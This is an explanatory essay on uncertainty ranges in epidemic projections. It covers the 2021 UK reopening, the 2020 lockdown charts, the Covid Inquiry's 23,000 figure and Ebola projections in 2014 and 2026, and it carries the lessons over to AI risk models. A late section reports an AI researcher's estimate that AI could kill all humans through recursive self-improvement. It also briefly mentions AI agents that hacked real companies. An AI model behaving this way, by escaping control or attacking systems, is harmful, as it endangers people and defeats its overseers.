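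### A hundred to ten thousand admissions a day

On 19 July 2021 the British government lifted most of England's remaining COVID-19 restrictions. SPI-M-O had projected that hospital admissions would then peak at between 100 and 10,000 a day. The actual peak was about 1,000, well within that range.

Streicher and colleagues argue that the range was still useless for planning. They say that preparing for the upper limit, as the government's advisers recommended, would have meant 9,000 beds too many. The excess could have been much larger, because patients stay for more than a day. If each stayed a week, 9,000 extra admissions a day would fill 63,000 beds.

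The range was also too narrow at first. Admissions stayed above its upper limit until about the end of July, and came within the range only once it had become much wider. The modellers were therefore overconfident about the early weeks, for which they had the best data, and very vague about the period that most worried ministers.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose hospitals could have coped with 3,000 COVID-19 admissions a day. A range of 100 to 2,500 would have reassured ministers, while a range of 4,000 to 40,000 would have made it clear that they needed to act, even though it is far wider than SPI-M-O's. SPI-M-O's range extended well to both sides of 3,000, so ministers needed to know the probability of exceeding that number. Narrowing the range without better evidence would only have hidden the uncertainty.

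### Scoring a range

A good range is both calibrated and sharp. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events occur, so over many forecasts, 90% ranges should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Sharpness means that the range is narrow. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a forecaster could easily fake it by giving a range from zero to the entire population nine times out of ten and a range certain to miss the outcome the tenth time.

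Statisticians combine the two properties in the interval score, for which lower is better:

interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the outcome to the range

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The symbol α stands for the probability that the outcome falls outside, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range and the miss counts 20 times. SPI-M-O's July projection was not presented as a 90% range, but treating it as one allows a comparison with two invented rivals. With an outcome of 1,000 admissions a day, the scores are:

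| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 400 | 20 × 200 = 4,000 | 4,400 |

The narrow range that missed the outcome scores better than the wide range that contained it. The size of the gap depends partly on the scale. If we score the logarithms of the numbers, so that going from 100 to 1,000 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, the scores are 2.0, 0.6 and 1.7. The order stays the same, but the narrow range that missed is now only slightly better than the wide one.

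The multiplier of 20 gives forecasters a reason to report the 90% range they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the score, but also takes 20 off if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 20. The same holds for lowering the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side.

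### What the forecast hubs found

One outcome is weak evidence of calibration, so epidemiologists have set up forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams in the same format before anyone knows the outcomes.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020. Ray and colleagues (2020) checked 2,512 of its early combined forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead. Between 92% and 96% of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges, so the calibration was close to ideal.

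Projections for several months ahead are harder to judge, because they can fail when the model is wrong or when its scenario does not happen. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to model the same scenarios, which specified conditions such as vaccine uptake and the spread of new variants. Howerton and colleagues (2023) compared the scenarios with events. While a scenario remained close to reality, they attributed any miss to the models. During those periods, the teams' combined ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. Scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant made them obsolete.

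FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks models by a weighted interval score, which combines the scores for several ranges. FluSight compares the models with a baseline that repeats last week's number of hospital admissions. Only 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in 2021–22, according to Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

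In the 2025–26 season, American flu admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the last full week of December. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that the hub's combined forecast was one of 12 that consistently beat the baseline in all jurisdictions. But its 50% and 95% ranges both missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Schienle (2026) describes a similar problem with German forecasts of respiratory infections in 2024–25. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but many models predicted a curve that was too flat and turned too early. For severe infections, they put the turn in late January instead of mid-February.

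Forecasts can be well calibrated on average and still fail when accuracy matters most. If a forecaster's 95% ranges contain the actual value in 50 weeks of the year and miss it in two, their success rate is 96%. But if hospitals fill up in those two weeks, the forecasts are of little use for planning beds.

A predicted total can also be correct when the predictions for its parts are wrong. CDC publishes an outlook for the whole respiratory season each August. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the overall peak was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. Such an outlook is more useful for planning hospital bed capacity than for ordering drugs against a particular virus.

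### Why combining models usually helps

A combined forecast, or ensemble, works because the errors of different models partly cancel. Suppose that all the models have errors of the same typical size and are as likely to be too high as too low. If n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

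Averaging ten models whose errors are independent (ρ = 0) cuts the error to 32% of a single model's. If the correlation is 0.5, the error falls only to 74%, and adding another 90 models lowers it only to 71%, because averaging any number of models does not cancel the errors they share.

An ensemble can be worth using even if it is not the best forecast, because someone choosing in November does not know which model will come first in May, and the ensemble is a fairly safe choice. FluSight's ensemble came seventh out of 39 models in 2025–26. The German ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike those in earlier projects, did not consistently beat individual models. Across Europe, a combined forecast of flu-like illness beat individual models in most countries over two seasons, though its ranges tended to be too narrow.

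Combining models is a poor choice when there is good evidence that one is better, because the weaker models pull the average away from it. It also fails when every model omits the same thing. For example, averaging all the vCJD models of 2003 would not have produced an estimate of deaths from blood transfusions.

### Experts with the same blind spot

The ranges in AI risk models come mostly from experts, who can all leave out the same thing, just as models can. Suppose nine cybersecurity experts estimate that a ransomware attack has a 20% to 30% chance of success, because they all assume victims can restore their files from backups. If AI helps criminals find and destroy the backups first, the true chance might be 60%. Asking ninety more people with the same training would make the range look better supported without making it more accurate.

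Even when each expert's ranges are reasonable, the range for total harm can be too narrow if the modellers wrongly treat the factors as independent. The more detailed the model, the more correlations they can miss. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

Disagreement about structure raises a different problem, because the way modellers combine their results can hide it. Suppose that a regulator must act if expected damage exceeds €800 million a year, and that two teams submit models:

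- one team assumes that defenders repair their software quickly, and gets a range of €100 million to €200 million;
- the other assumes that attackers stay ahead, and gets €900 million to €1.1 billion.

Averaging the two teams' lower ends and upper ends gives a range of €500 million to €650 million. The AI system then appears to be safely below the threshold, although neither team believes the damage would be in that range and one thinks the system is well over the threshold.

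Modellers can instead draw half of their simulated results from each model, a method called a linear opinion pool. The range then runs from roughly €100 million to €1.1 billion, with about a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined its models this way, and SaferAI does something similar when it picks one expert at random for each simulation. The pooled range reflects the disagreement between the models, but its two end points don't show the gap in the middle. The regulator would learn more from seeing both models, because the useful question is how fast defenders actually repair their software.

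Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for using several models. They argue that an estimate deserves more confidence when models with different assumptions agree on it, and that when the models disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter most. They also mention Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters and epidemiologists use to give more weight to models that have predicted well. This method requires a record of predictions and outcomes. Flu forecasters get a new outcome every week, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no outcomes to compare with their predictions, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement.

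Ordinary cybercrime is common enough for a forecasting hub to score predictions of it. Modellers could predict next quarter's ransomware losses and learn within months how often their ranges contained the actual losses. But good scores on routine losses would be weak evidence that their ranges for a first AI-enabled blackout were reliable, because even well-calibrated flu forecasters struggle to predict the peak of an ordinary winter.

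## How projections are communicated, misread and politicized

An uncertainty range helps only the people who see it, and most people never see the paper in which modellers publish one. They see a headline about a press conference, where an official showed a slide based on a summary of the paper. The table follows an invented projection through these steps:

| Step | What somebody writes or says | What has dropped out |
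|---|---|---|
| Commission | "How bad could this winter be if we add no restrictions?" | Questions nobody asked, such as what restrictions would cost |
| Paper | "If contacts stay at their early October level, deaths will peak at between 400 and 3,000 a day. Our other scenarios give lower peaks." | Doubts the modellers could not put into numbers |
| Summary | "Without new restrictions, deaths could peak at between 400 and 3,000 a day." | The date of the data and the other scenarios |
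| Briefing | "We could see up to 3,000 deaths a day." | The condition and the lower end |
| Headline | "3,000 deaths a day by Christmas" | "Could" and "up to" |

Nobody in this chain has invented anything, yet a projection has turned into a forecast.

Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021) describes how several British newspapers reported in July 2020 that lockdown might cause 200,000 extra deaths. They wrote that delays to treatment could kill up to 25,000 people in the first six months, but left out the lower end of the range, which was 12,000. They also reported that the recession could cause as many as 12,000 deaths a year, but only one of the three articles Full Fact checked mentioned that this range began at 600.

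Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, told Full Fact that the articles were often good. But sub-editors picked the bigger number for the headline, and people shared the headline. Newspapers that opposed restrictions sometimes chose the smallest number instead. The modellers' own wording was sometimes unhelpful too. SPI-M called its results "neither forecasts nor predictions" but used the technical term "prediction intervals" for some of the ranges.

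Medley told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his job was to inform the government, and that he did not think anyone had the job of explaining the models to the public.

### Choosing what to model

Politics can shape a projection before anyone runs the model. Medley argued that no epidemic model can be neutral about policy, because it has to assume some government response, and doing nothing is also a policy. According to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*, a report of his evidence to the UK's public inquiry, the government did not tell his group in 2020 which policies it was considering or what outcome it would count as a success, so the modellers had to guess. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also lists the lack of clearly stated objectives among the things that made scientific advice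 less effective.

This improved in January 2021, when the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy, began sending officials to the modellers' meetings. The modellers gathered that ministers wanted to avoid another major surge over the next six months. They could then give usable advice, which was to lift restrictions slowly, in an order that let analysts measure the effect of each step before the next one.

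Without a stated aim, the choice of what to count can determine which policy looks better. Suppose that one policy leads to 10,000 deaths and closes schools for two months, while another leads to 11,000 deaths and keeps them open. The first looks better if ministers ask only about deaths, but if they also ask about schooling, they have to weigh two months of it against 1,000 deaths. Ministers told SPI-M-O that they were most interested in hospital admissions, so the models projected admissions. Medley hoped that others in government were adding the economic effects, but his group did not see that work.

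Modellers who work closely with ministers also risk being steered towards convenient questions. After Medley's exchange with Nelson, the sociologist Robert Dingwall accused the team of an "unquestioning response to the brief". Medley called this unfair. He said the modellers were unpaid, independent academics who could model whatever they liked, but that there was no point in modelling something that didn't interest decision-makers.

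That is a good reason to talk to ministers, but a poor reason to leave out scenarios in which they would not need to act. A minister who is about to close restaurants needs to know how plausible it is that the closure would be unnecessary. Outsiders could judge the choice of scenarios more easily if governments published each commission with the results and showed which scenarios ministers had requested and which the modellers had added.

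AI modellers face the same choice. The SaferAI team explained how it narrowed 560 possible scenarios to nine. A developer that did not explain its selection could leave out the most worrying scenarios without saying anything false.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of winter scenarios from four modelling teams. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* reported that this scenario dated from 9 October and that Cambridge had updated its model twice since.

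Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, checked the curves against the actual deaths. The government had not given them the underlying data, so they used software to read the values for 1 November off the chart:

| Source | Deaths a day on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
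| University of Warwick | 234 |
| Actual average | just over 200 |

New restrictions cannot explain the gap, because deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so measures introduced after 9 October could hardly have changed the number by 1 November. The highest curve was already about five times too high when Vallance showed it.

There was a case for a lockdown even without that curve. The chart showed daily deaths quadrupling from 1,000 on 1 November to the peak. Quadrupling from 200 instead gives 800 a day, which is close to England's worst weeks in April 2020. This is only a rough correction, because an epidemic that starts lower may also be growing more slowly. But deaths were rising fast. In September Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, had been criticized for saying there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November, and England and Wales had almost reached that level by the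 end of October. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke complained that the out-of-date projections had "muddied the waters".

Critics could also be selective. Goodenough, writing in The Spectator, compared the 4,000 figure with the 136 deaths announced the day before, a Monday, when British counts were usually low because of weekend reporting delays.

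Vallance told MPs that he had not meant to frighten people. He also said it was regrettable if the nuances had not come across, as reported in Research Professional News' *MPs question the chief scientific and medical advisers*. He asked the Science and Technology Committee to look instead at the projection for the next six weeks, because projections are less reliable the further ahead they go.

But the six-week slides also contained an error. The government later cut the upper end for hospital admissions from 9,000 to 6,000 a day. It also cut the upper end for deaths from 1,500 to just under 1,000, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. In a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2020), a minister told the House of Lords that the error was presentational and the central case had been correct. He was right about the central case,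 but headline writers tend to use the upper end.

The Office for Statistics Regulation objected mainly that the government had not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case Johnson had referred to. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* argued that a government citing a model to justify an important decision should publish the results, methods and key assumptions at the same time. *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (Vallance, 2020) agreed that timely publication mattered and pointed out that the government's scientific advisers had already published more than 400 items.

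Prompt publication would have let anyone compare the curves with the current number of deaths on the evening of the announcement. Yet officials kept announcing figures without promptly publishing the reasoning behind them, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter called such announcements "number theatre". In December 2021, officials estimated that Omicron was causing 200,000 infections a day but released their reasoning only after the regulator stepped in.

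The chart also gave opponents of lockdown a lasting argument. In City AM's *UK’s second lockdown was based on ‘wildly incorrect’ Covid-19 modelling, MPs told*, the Conservative MP Steve Baker says a leak of the projections "bounced" Johnson into the decision.

### The 23,000 deaths

A number can also come to seem more certain as people summarise it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined what would have happened if England had locked down a week earlier in March 2020. Ferguson estimated, based on a paper by Knock and colleagues, that first-wave deaths would have been 48% lower. The Inquiry subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual number and concluded that about 23,000 deaths would have been avoided.

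The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was more cautious about a modelling result in the main body of its report than in the summaries, which more people would read. In the main body of the 800-page report, published in November 2025, it wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented deaths. In the executive summary, it wrote that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced", and in the still shorter summary for the public, it used the words "modelling shows".

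In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry with two complaints. The first was that the word "established" overstated how certain the result was, given the model's unavoidable assumptions and the range around its estimate. For example, Wood and colleagues had found that infections were already falling before the lockdown began. If they are right, the legal order mattered less, and the earlier voluntary measures more, than a reader of the summary would think.

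The second complaint was that the Inquiry had described the wrong counterfactual, the imagined history that a model compares with the real one. The government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry presented the 23,000 as the effect of moving only the lockdown a week earlier, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both measures.

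An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that infections quadruple in a week without any measures and grow by half in a week of voluntary ones. If there are 100 infections a day on 9 March, there will be 400 on 16 March and 600 on 23 March, when the lockdown stops the growth. The alternatives are:

| What moves a week earlier | Infections a day when lockdown begins | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
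| Nothing | 600 | none |
| Lockdown only | 400 | 33% |
| Voluntary measures and lockdown | 150 | 75% |

If infections then fall at the same rate in every case, deaths after the lockdown fall in roughly these proportions. The regulator did not estimate the real difference, which could be larger or smaller.

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and that the executive summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty. He said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter beside the report. But he maintained the finding that the government should have locked down a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. He said this finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model. The regulator had not questioned it.

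Connah conceded much less on the counterfactual. He noted that Knock and colleagues had not made clear how they treated the voluntary measures, and said that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position". The first point is fair, and the regulator had made it too. The second is unconvincing, because a warning about uncertainty does not help if the number estimates the effect of a different policy. The figure is partly evidence for starting voluntary measures sooner, and the Inquiry itself thought that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

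### A benchmark at the White House

American officials also used projected deaths to support a policy. On 29 March 2020 President Donald Trump extended federal advice on social distancing to the end of April. Two days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the virus, presented projections of 1.5 million to 2.2 million American deaths without any intervention and 100,000 to 240,000 with distancing. The 2.2 million figure matched the one in Report 9. The White House did not publish the calculation behind the lower range.

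The high projection gave people a reason to accept the restrictions, but it was also a benchmark that could make a very large death toll look like a success. Trump said that keeping deaths between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean that "we altogether have done a very good job". The official count passed 100,000 in late May and 240,000 in November. A government cannot take credit for the whole difference between the actual toll and a projection that leaves out the precautions people would have taken voluntarily.

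### Did modellers favour gloom?

By 2021 some British critics were calling the modellers doom-mongers, and they could point to several projections that had been too high. In July 2021 Ferguson said that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable" once England reopened. Cases did not reach that level that summer, and he later attributed part of his error to unusual levels of contact during the European football championship. The Omicron projections five months later were also too high.

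Medley and other modellers replied that they had no policy to promote. Mark Jit, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, told Full Fact that modellers also catch COVID-19, send their children to school and live under lockdowns. Full Fact added that a projection can turn out wrong because a government acted on it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who belonged to SPI-M, blamed the media, which he said had jumped on the worst case every time he could recall.

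If officials, leakers or editors always choose the highest of several projections, the public will usually see an exaggerated number, even if no modeller is biased. Suppose that four teams are each as likely to be too high as too low, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the highest of their four projections is too high is 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94%.

At the Omicron hearing the committee's chair, Greg Clark, suggested that the pressure to warn of bad outcomes could lead to unconscious pessimism. Medley had said that the worst thing for him would be for the government to ask, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" If an adviser gets ten times as much blame per death for underestimating the toll as for overestimating it, they minimise their expected blame by naming a figure that the outcome has only a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding. An adviser with no political aims would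 do the same, so the modellers' assurances about their motives do not address Clark's concern.

Epidemic projections were not consistently too pessimistic. Report 9's suppression scenarios underestimated deaths in the first wave, and the American forecast hub's early ranges for deaths were well calibrated. The charge of excessive pessimism is most plausible for worst-case planning scenarios, which were also the ones politicians and journalists were most likely to quote.

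### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Officials might leave out ranges because they fear that people will trust an uncertain number less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments and 5,780 participants. Participants read a fact on a subject such as global warming or immigration, and were randomly assigned to see the number alone, the number with a numerical range, or the number with a warning in words that it could be higher or lower. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website, among its readers.

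People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Psychologists usually call a difference of around 0.2 standard deviations small. At that size, a random person who had seen the uncertainty would still have a 44% chance of trusting the number more than a random person who had not.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In an international experiment with 10,519 people, giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Further experiments gave similar results for current and future COVID-19 figures and for environmental and economic ones. Saying that a number was uncertain without indicating by how much could lower trust in both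 the number and its source.

Participants in these experiments read a single message and did not later learn that the number was wrong. Kreps and Kriner came closer to testing the effect of such a discovery in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), a set of five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty of COVID-19 models could raise support for using them in the short term, but that learning projections had been reversed could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science.

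This suggests that fear of losing trust is a weak reason to hide an ordinary range, and that vague warnings are a poor substitute for one. It doesn't show that a range as wide as 600 to 6,000 deaths a day would be harmless. The Inquiry could have replaced "established" with "estimated", but readers would have learned more from a range around the 23,000 figure.

### An estimate of human extinction

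In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

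Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was a personal judgement, not the output of a risk model. He gave no chain of steps whose probabilities others could dispute. The estimate also has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He thinks most of the danger lies in systems that do not exist yet, so a 10% risk over ten years does not mean a risk of about 1% a year, starting immediately. A regulator who assumed the risk was spread evenly might restrict products already on sale, while one who accepted Hubinger's view would look harder at how companies use AI to develop the next generation.

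The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, although neither man had said it. It shortened the period for the 10% risk from ten years to about four, which made the claim much more alarming. The article's opening points attributed the estimate correctly.

Other reports kept different parts of the message:

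- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline but included the caveat about current models.
- City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* included both the caveat and the reference to self-improvement.
- The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that the figure was neither a company forecast nor a measurement, but left out the caveat.
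- State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) included the caveat and explained that the number was a considered guess.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) left out the caveat and compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly severe result, and Nolan called this close to Hubinger's figure. Hubinger's claim was considerably stronger, because the survey question set no ten-year limit and covered outcomes other than extinction.

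Leaving out the caveat also misdirected some of the criticism. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quoted the estimate without the caveat, suggested that Hubinger probably meant AI agents like those that had hacked real companies that summer, and argued that Anthropic could simply stop building them. Newport may be right that such agents are dangerous, but Hubinger had said that his main worry was something else.

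*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that some critics thought the warnings were meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract favourable regulation. Curi, Mills and Fried thought it reckless not to take seriously people who had seen unreleased models. A regulator cannot tell from either argument whether the 10% estimate is about right. Insiders have better information about new systems, but they also have financial interests and colleagues who share their assumptions.

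Howdon and Heneghan could show within two days that the 4,000-deaths curve was too high, because it included a value for 1 November. Hubinger's estimate has no intermediate values to check. Coxon came slightly closer to a testable claim when he told The Wall Street Journal that, in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But he said only that this could happen, so he won't be proved wrong if things are still under control when 2028 begins.

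## How projections change events and how they should be updated

A warning can fail to come true because people believed it. If modellers project 20,000 cases without new measures and an alarmed government isolates the sick, only 2,000 people may fall ill. A projection is self-defeating when it leads people to prevent the outcome it describes. Strictly speaking, the lower number does not prove the projection wrong, because the projection assumed no new measures. But most people thought they had heard an unconditional forecast of 20,000 cases, and that forecast would have been wrong.

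Critics then point out that the disaster never came, and the modellers reply that it never came because they gave warning. Neither argument is worth much on its own. Take someone who starts out thinking that a model has a 50% chance of being good:

| What people did | Chance of no disaster if the model is good | Chance of no disaster if the model is bad | Belief in the model after no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
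| Nothing | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Acted effectively | 90% | 95% | 49% |

The lack of a disaster is strong evidence against the model if nobody acted. It is almost no evidence if people acted effectively, because a disaster was then unlikely whether the model was good or bad.

### Telling a good warning from a bad model

Other evidence can help to separate the two:

- **Early figures.** A projection should match the data for the weeks before anyone's response could take effect. The curve that reached 4,000 deaths a day in 2020 failed this test.
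- **Timing.** If infections began to fall before people acted, the action did not start the fall.
- **Mechanism.** A government that gives isolation the credit should be able to show that more patients went into isolation.
- **Comparison.** If similar places ignored the warning and also escaped, the model was probably too pessimistic.

These checks don't always settle the matter. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, but people responded extensively. Streicher and colleagues applied a current statistical method to the cases reported in London up to 20 March 2020 and found that R had probably fallen below 1 before the lockdown of 23 March. Testing was too limited for this to be strong evidence, but Wood's work on deaths suggests the same.

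If they are right, the legal order did not reverse London's epidemic. But Report 9 had come out a week before the order, on the day the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Streicher and colleagues say Londoners may have stayed at home because of such warnings, or the model may have overestimated the danger. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

### The 1.4 million cases in West Africa

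In September 2014, Ebola was spreading exponentially in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The CDC projected that without further measures or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. It also estimated that there were 2.5 real cases for every reported one, which raised the projection to about 1.4 million, the figure that made the headlines.

The CDC published a much more hopeful scenario alongside it. If 70% of patients moved into treatment units, or into homes and community centres where they were less likely to infect others, the epidemic would be almost over by the same date.

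The high figure of 550,000 depended on growth continuing at the same rate for almost four months. The CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, so reaching 550,000 would take about six doublings in 112 days, or one every 18 days. With a doubling every 25 days, the total would have been about 180,000.

The West African epidemic ended with more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths. About 25,000 of the cases were in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection of reported cases was 22 times too high. Critics often make it look 56 times too high by comparing the final count of reported cases with the 1.4 million, which includes unreported cases.

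People still disagree about whether the projection helped to prevent the outcome. Its defenders argue that it contributed to the large international response, but the timing casts some doubt on that claim. A week before the CDC published its figures, President Barack Obama announced that the United States would send up to 3,000 troops, although officials may have seen the modelling earlier. In Liberia, new cases were falling by October, and the first treatment units built by American troops opened in November. By then Liberians had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. In Sierra Leone, cases kept rising until about the end of November, so foreign help had more time to make a difference there.

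The projection was therefore a poor guide to what would have happened in Liberia without that help, mainly because it assumed that frightened people would carry on as before. The comparison between the two scenarios was more reliable. It showed that isolating enough patients could end the epidemic, and governments could act on that without believing there would be 1.4 million cases.

### Ebola in Congo in 2026

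On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or drug. Three weeks later the CDC published another projection, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026).

The team used a branching process, a simulation that starts with one infected person and draws at random how many others that person infects and when. It then does the same for each of those people, until the chain dies out or deaths reach 5,000. Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May, but nobody knew the true total, so the team tried 50, 100 and 200. For each total, they kept 500 simulated outbreaks that had reached it by that date.

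From 24 May, health workers in the simulation isolated a fixed share of patients, on average two days after symptoms began. Isolated patients infected nobody else. The table gives the chances of a very large outbreak by 22 August, assuming 50 deaths at the start. The approximate values of R are the median R0 of 2.51 multiplied by the share of patients not isolated.

| Share of patients isolated | R | At least 20,000 cases | At least 4,000 deaths |
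|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

In a fourth scenario, with 95% isolation, every simulated outbreak stayed below 10,000 cases. With 70% isolation, the chance of reaching 10,000 cases also depended on how many people had died by 24 May. It was 6% if 50 had died and 42% if 200 had.

The projection also depended heavily on R0. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) warned in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) that the CDC might be overestimating infections, because an earlier outbreak of the same virus had an estimated R0 of only 1.37 and because the model left out the precautions people take on their own. Isolating 27% of patients would be enough to stop growth if R0 were 1.37, but 60% would be needed if it were 2.51. At the time, estimates for the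 new outbreak ranged from 1.29 to 3.06, so the data could not rule out either value.

Jason Asher, who heads the CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters that "a scenario is not a forecast." But at the same briefing, the head of the CDC's Ebola response, Satish Pillai, said that isolation seemed to be at the lower end of the scenarios (CDC, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). Together, the two statements came close to a forecast. *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (ABC News, 2026) reported a "strong likelihood" of more than 20,000 cases and 4,000 deaths without urgent action. Yet even with only 20% isolation, the simulations gave about a one-in-three chance that cases would stay below 20,000.

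### How many cases were there?

By 22 August Congo had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. That is just over a quarter of 20,000 cases and about two-thirds of 4,000 deaths.

However, the simulation counted everyone who caught the virus, tested or not, so confirmed cases are the wrong comparison. Estimates of the undercount varied widely. In June one modelling group, whose work the ECDC reviewed, put infections at 3.0 to 10.2 times the confirmed cases. In July the emergencies chief of the World Health Organization (WHO) said the outbreak was at least two to four times the official count, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026). On 20 August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa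 CDC) said there had probably been 10,000 to 15,000 cases. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) attributes that estimate to modelling by Congo's biomedical research institute and Imperial College London.

| Way of counting | Cases by about 22 August | Over 10,000? | Over 20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 5,514 | No | No |
| Africa CDC's August estimate | 10,000 to 15,000 | Yes | No |
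| Confirmed cases × WHO's July ratio | 11,000 to 22,000 | Yes | Only at the top of the range |
| Confirmed cases × the June ratio | 16,500 to 56,000 | Yes | Over most of the range |

The June ratio is probably too high for August, because laboratories could test more people by then. Africa CDC's estimate is the most recent but not very precise either. The agency also said that only 30% to 40% of cases were being found, which would imply 12,800 to 17,000 cases on the count it was using.

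Counting deaths instead of cases could lead to a different verdict. If a third of deaths went unrecorded, the true toll was about 4,000 by 22 August, even if there were far fewer than 20,000 cases. There is some evidence that deaths went unrecorded. Daily Sabah's *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026) reports that in November gravediggers in the city of Bunia were burying far more people than official Ebola records accounted for. But the cases that health workers miss are often milder, so they may have missed a smaller share of deaths than of cases.

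### Which scenario came true?

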